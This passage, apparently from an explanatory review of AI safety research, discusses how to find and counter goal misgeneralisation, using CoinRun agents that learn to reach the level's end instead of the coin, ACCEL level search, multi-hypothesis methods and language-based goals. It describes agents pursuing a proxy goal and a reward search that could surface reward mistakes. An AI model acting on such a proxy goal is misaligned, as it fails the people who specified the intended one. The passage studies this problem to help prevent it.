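### Finding the correlate in the first place

Someone has to suspect that the coin's position matters before deciding to move it. CoinRun's 100,000 training levels varied in many ways, but not in the coin's position, and Langosco and colleagues leave open which kinds of variety are most useful. Training examples that separate the goal from a correlate are hard to design when nobody suspects the correlate, especially for a language model, whose training data contain countless regularities.

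Developers may not need to identify the correlate themselves, because a search can find levels that separate it from the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that training can include levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, and that the reward is correct in those levels. When the initial training distribution contained no such levels, the search method ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralisation only if its edits could create them. Developers therefore still had to allow edits that moved the cheese, but deciding that objects may move is easier than guessing which object's position an agent has come to rely on.

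The researchers also expect more capable systems to be better at finding levels with high regret. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that a reward is most likely to be wrong in unusual situations. A stronger search would then find more of the reward's mistakes and train the agent on them.

Methods that learn several hypotheses can discover a correlate from unlabelled data, provided the data include cases where it separates from the goal. Such cases may arise once people start using a system, but by then the system may already be acting on the wrong goal. Asking for help requires even less foresight, since the agent only has to recognise that something is unfamiliar, but in CoinRun the agent failed to do this.

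Developers could also give evidence about the goal in words. *GIFT* (2026) proposes basing a robot's learned reward on a person's high-level intent instead of on correlations in the training situations, so that the reward can adapt to new situations without retraining. The explanations given to agents in the odd-one-out task similarly named the feature that mattered. For this to work, the system must have learned what the words mean from situations that separate the same features. If it had encountered "coin" only in CoinRun's training levels, the word could just as well mean the end of the level.
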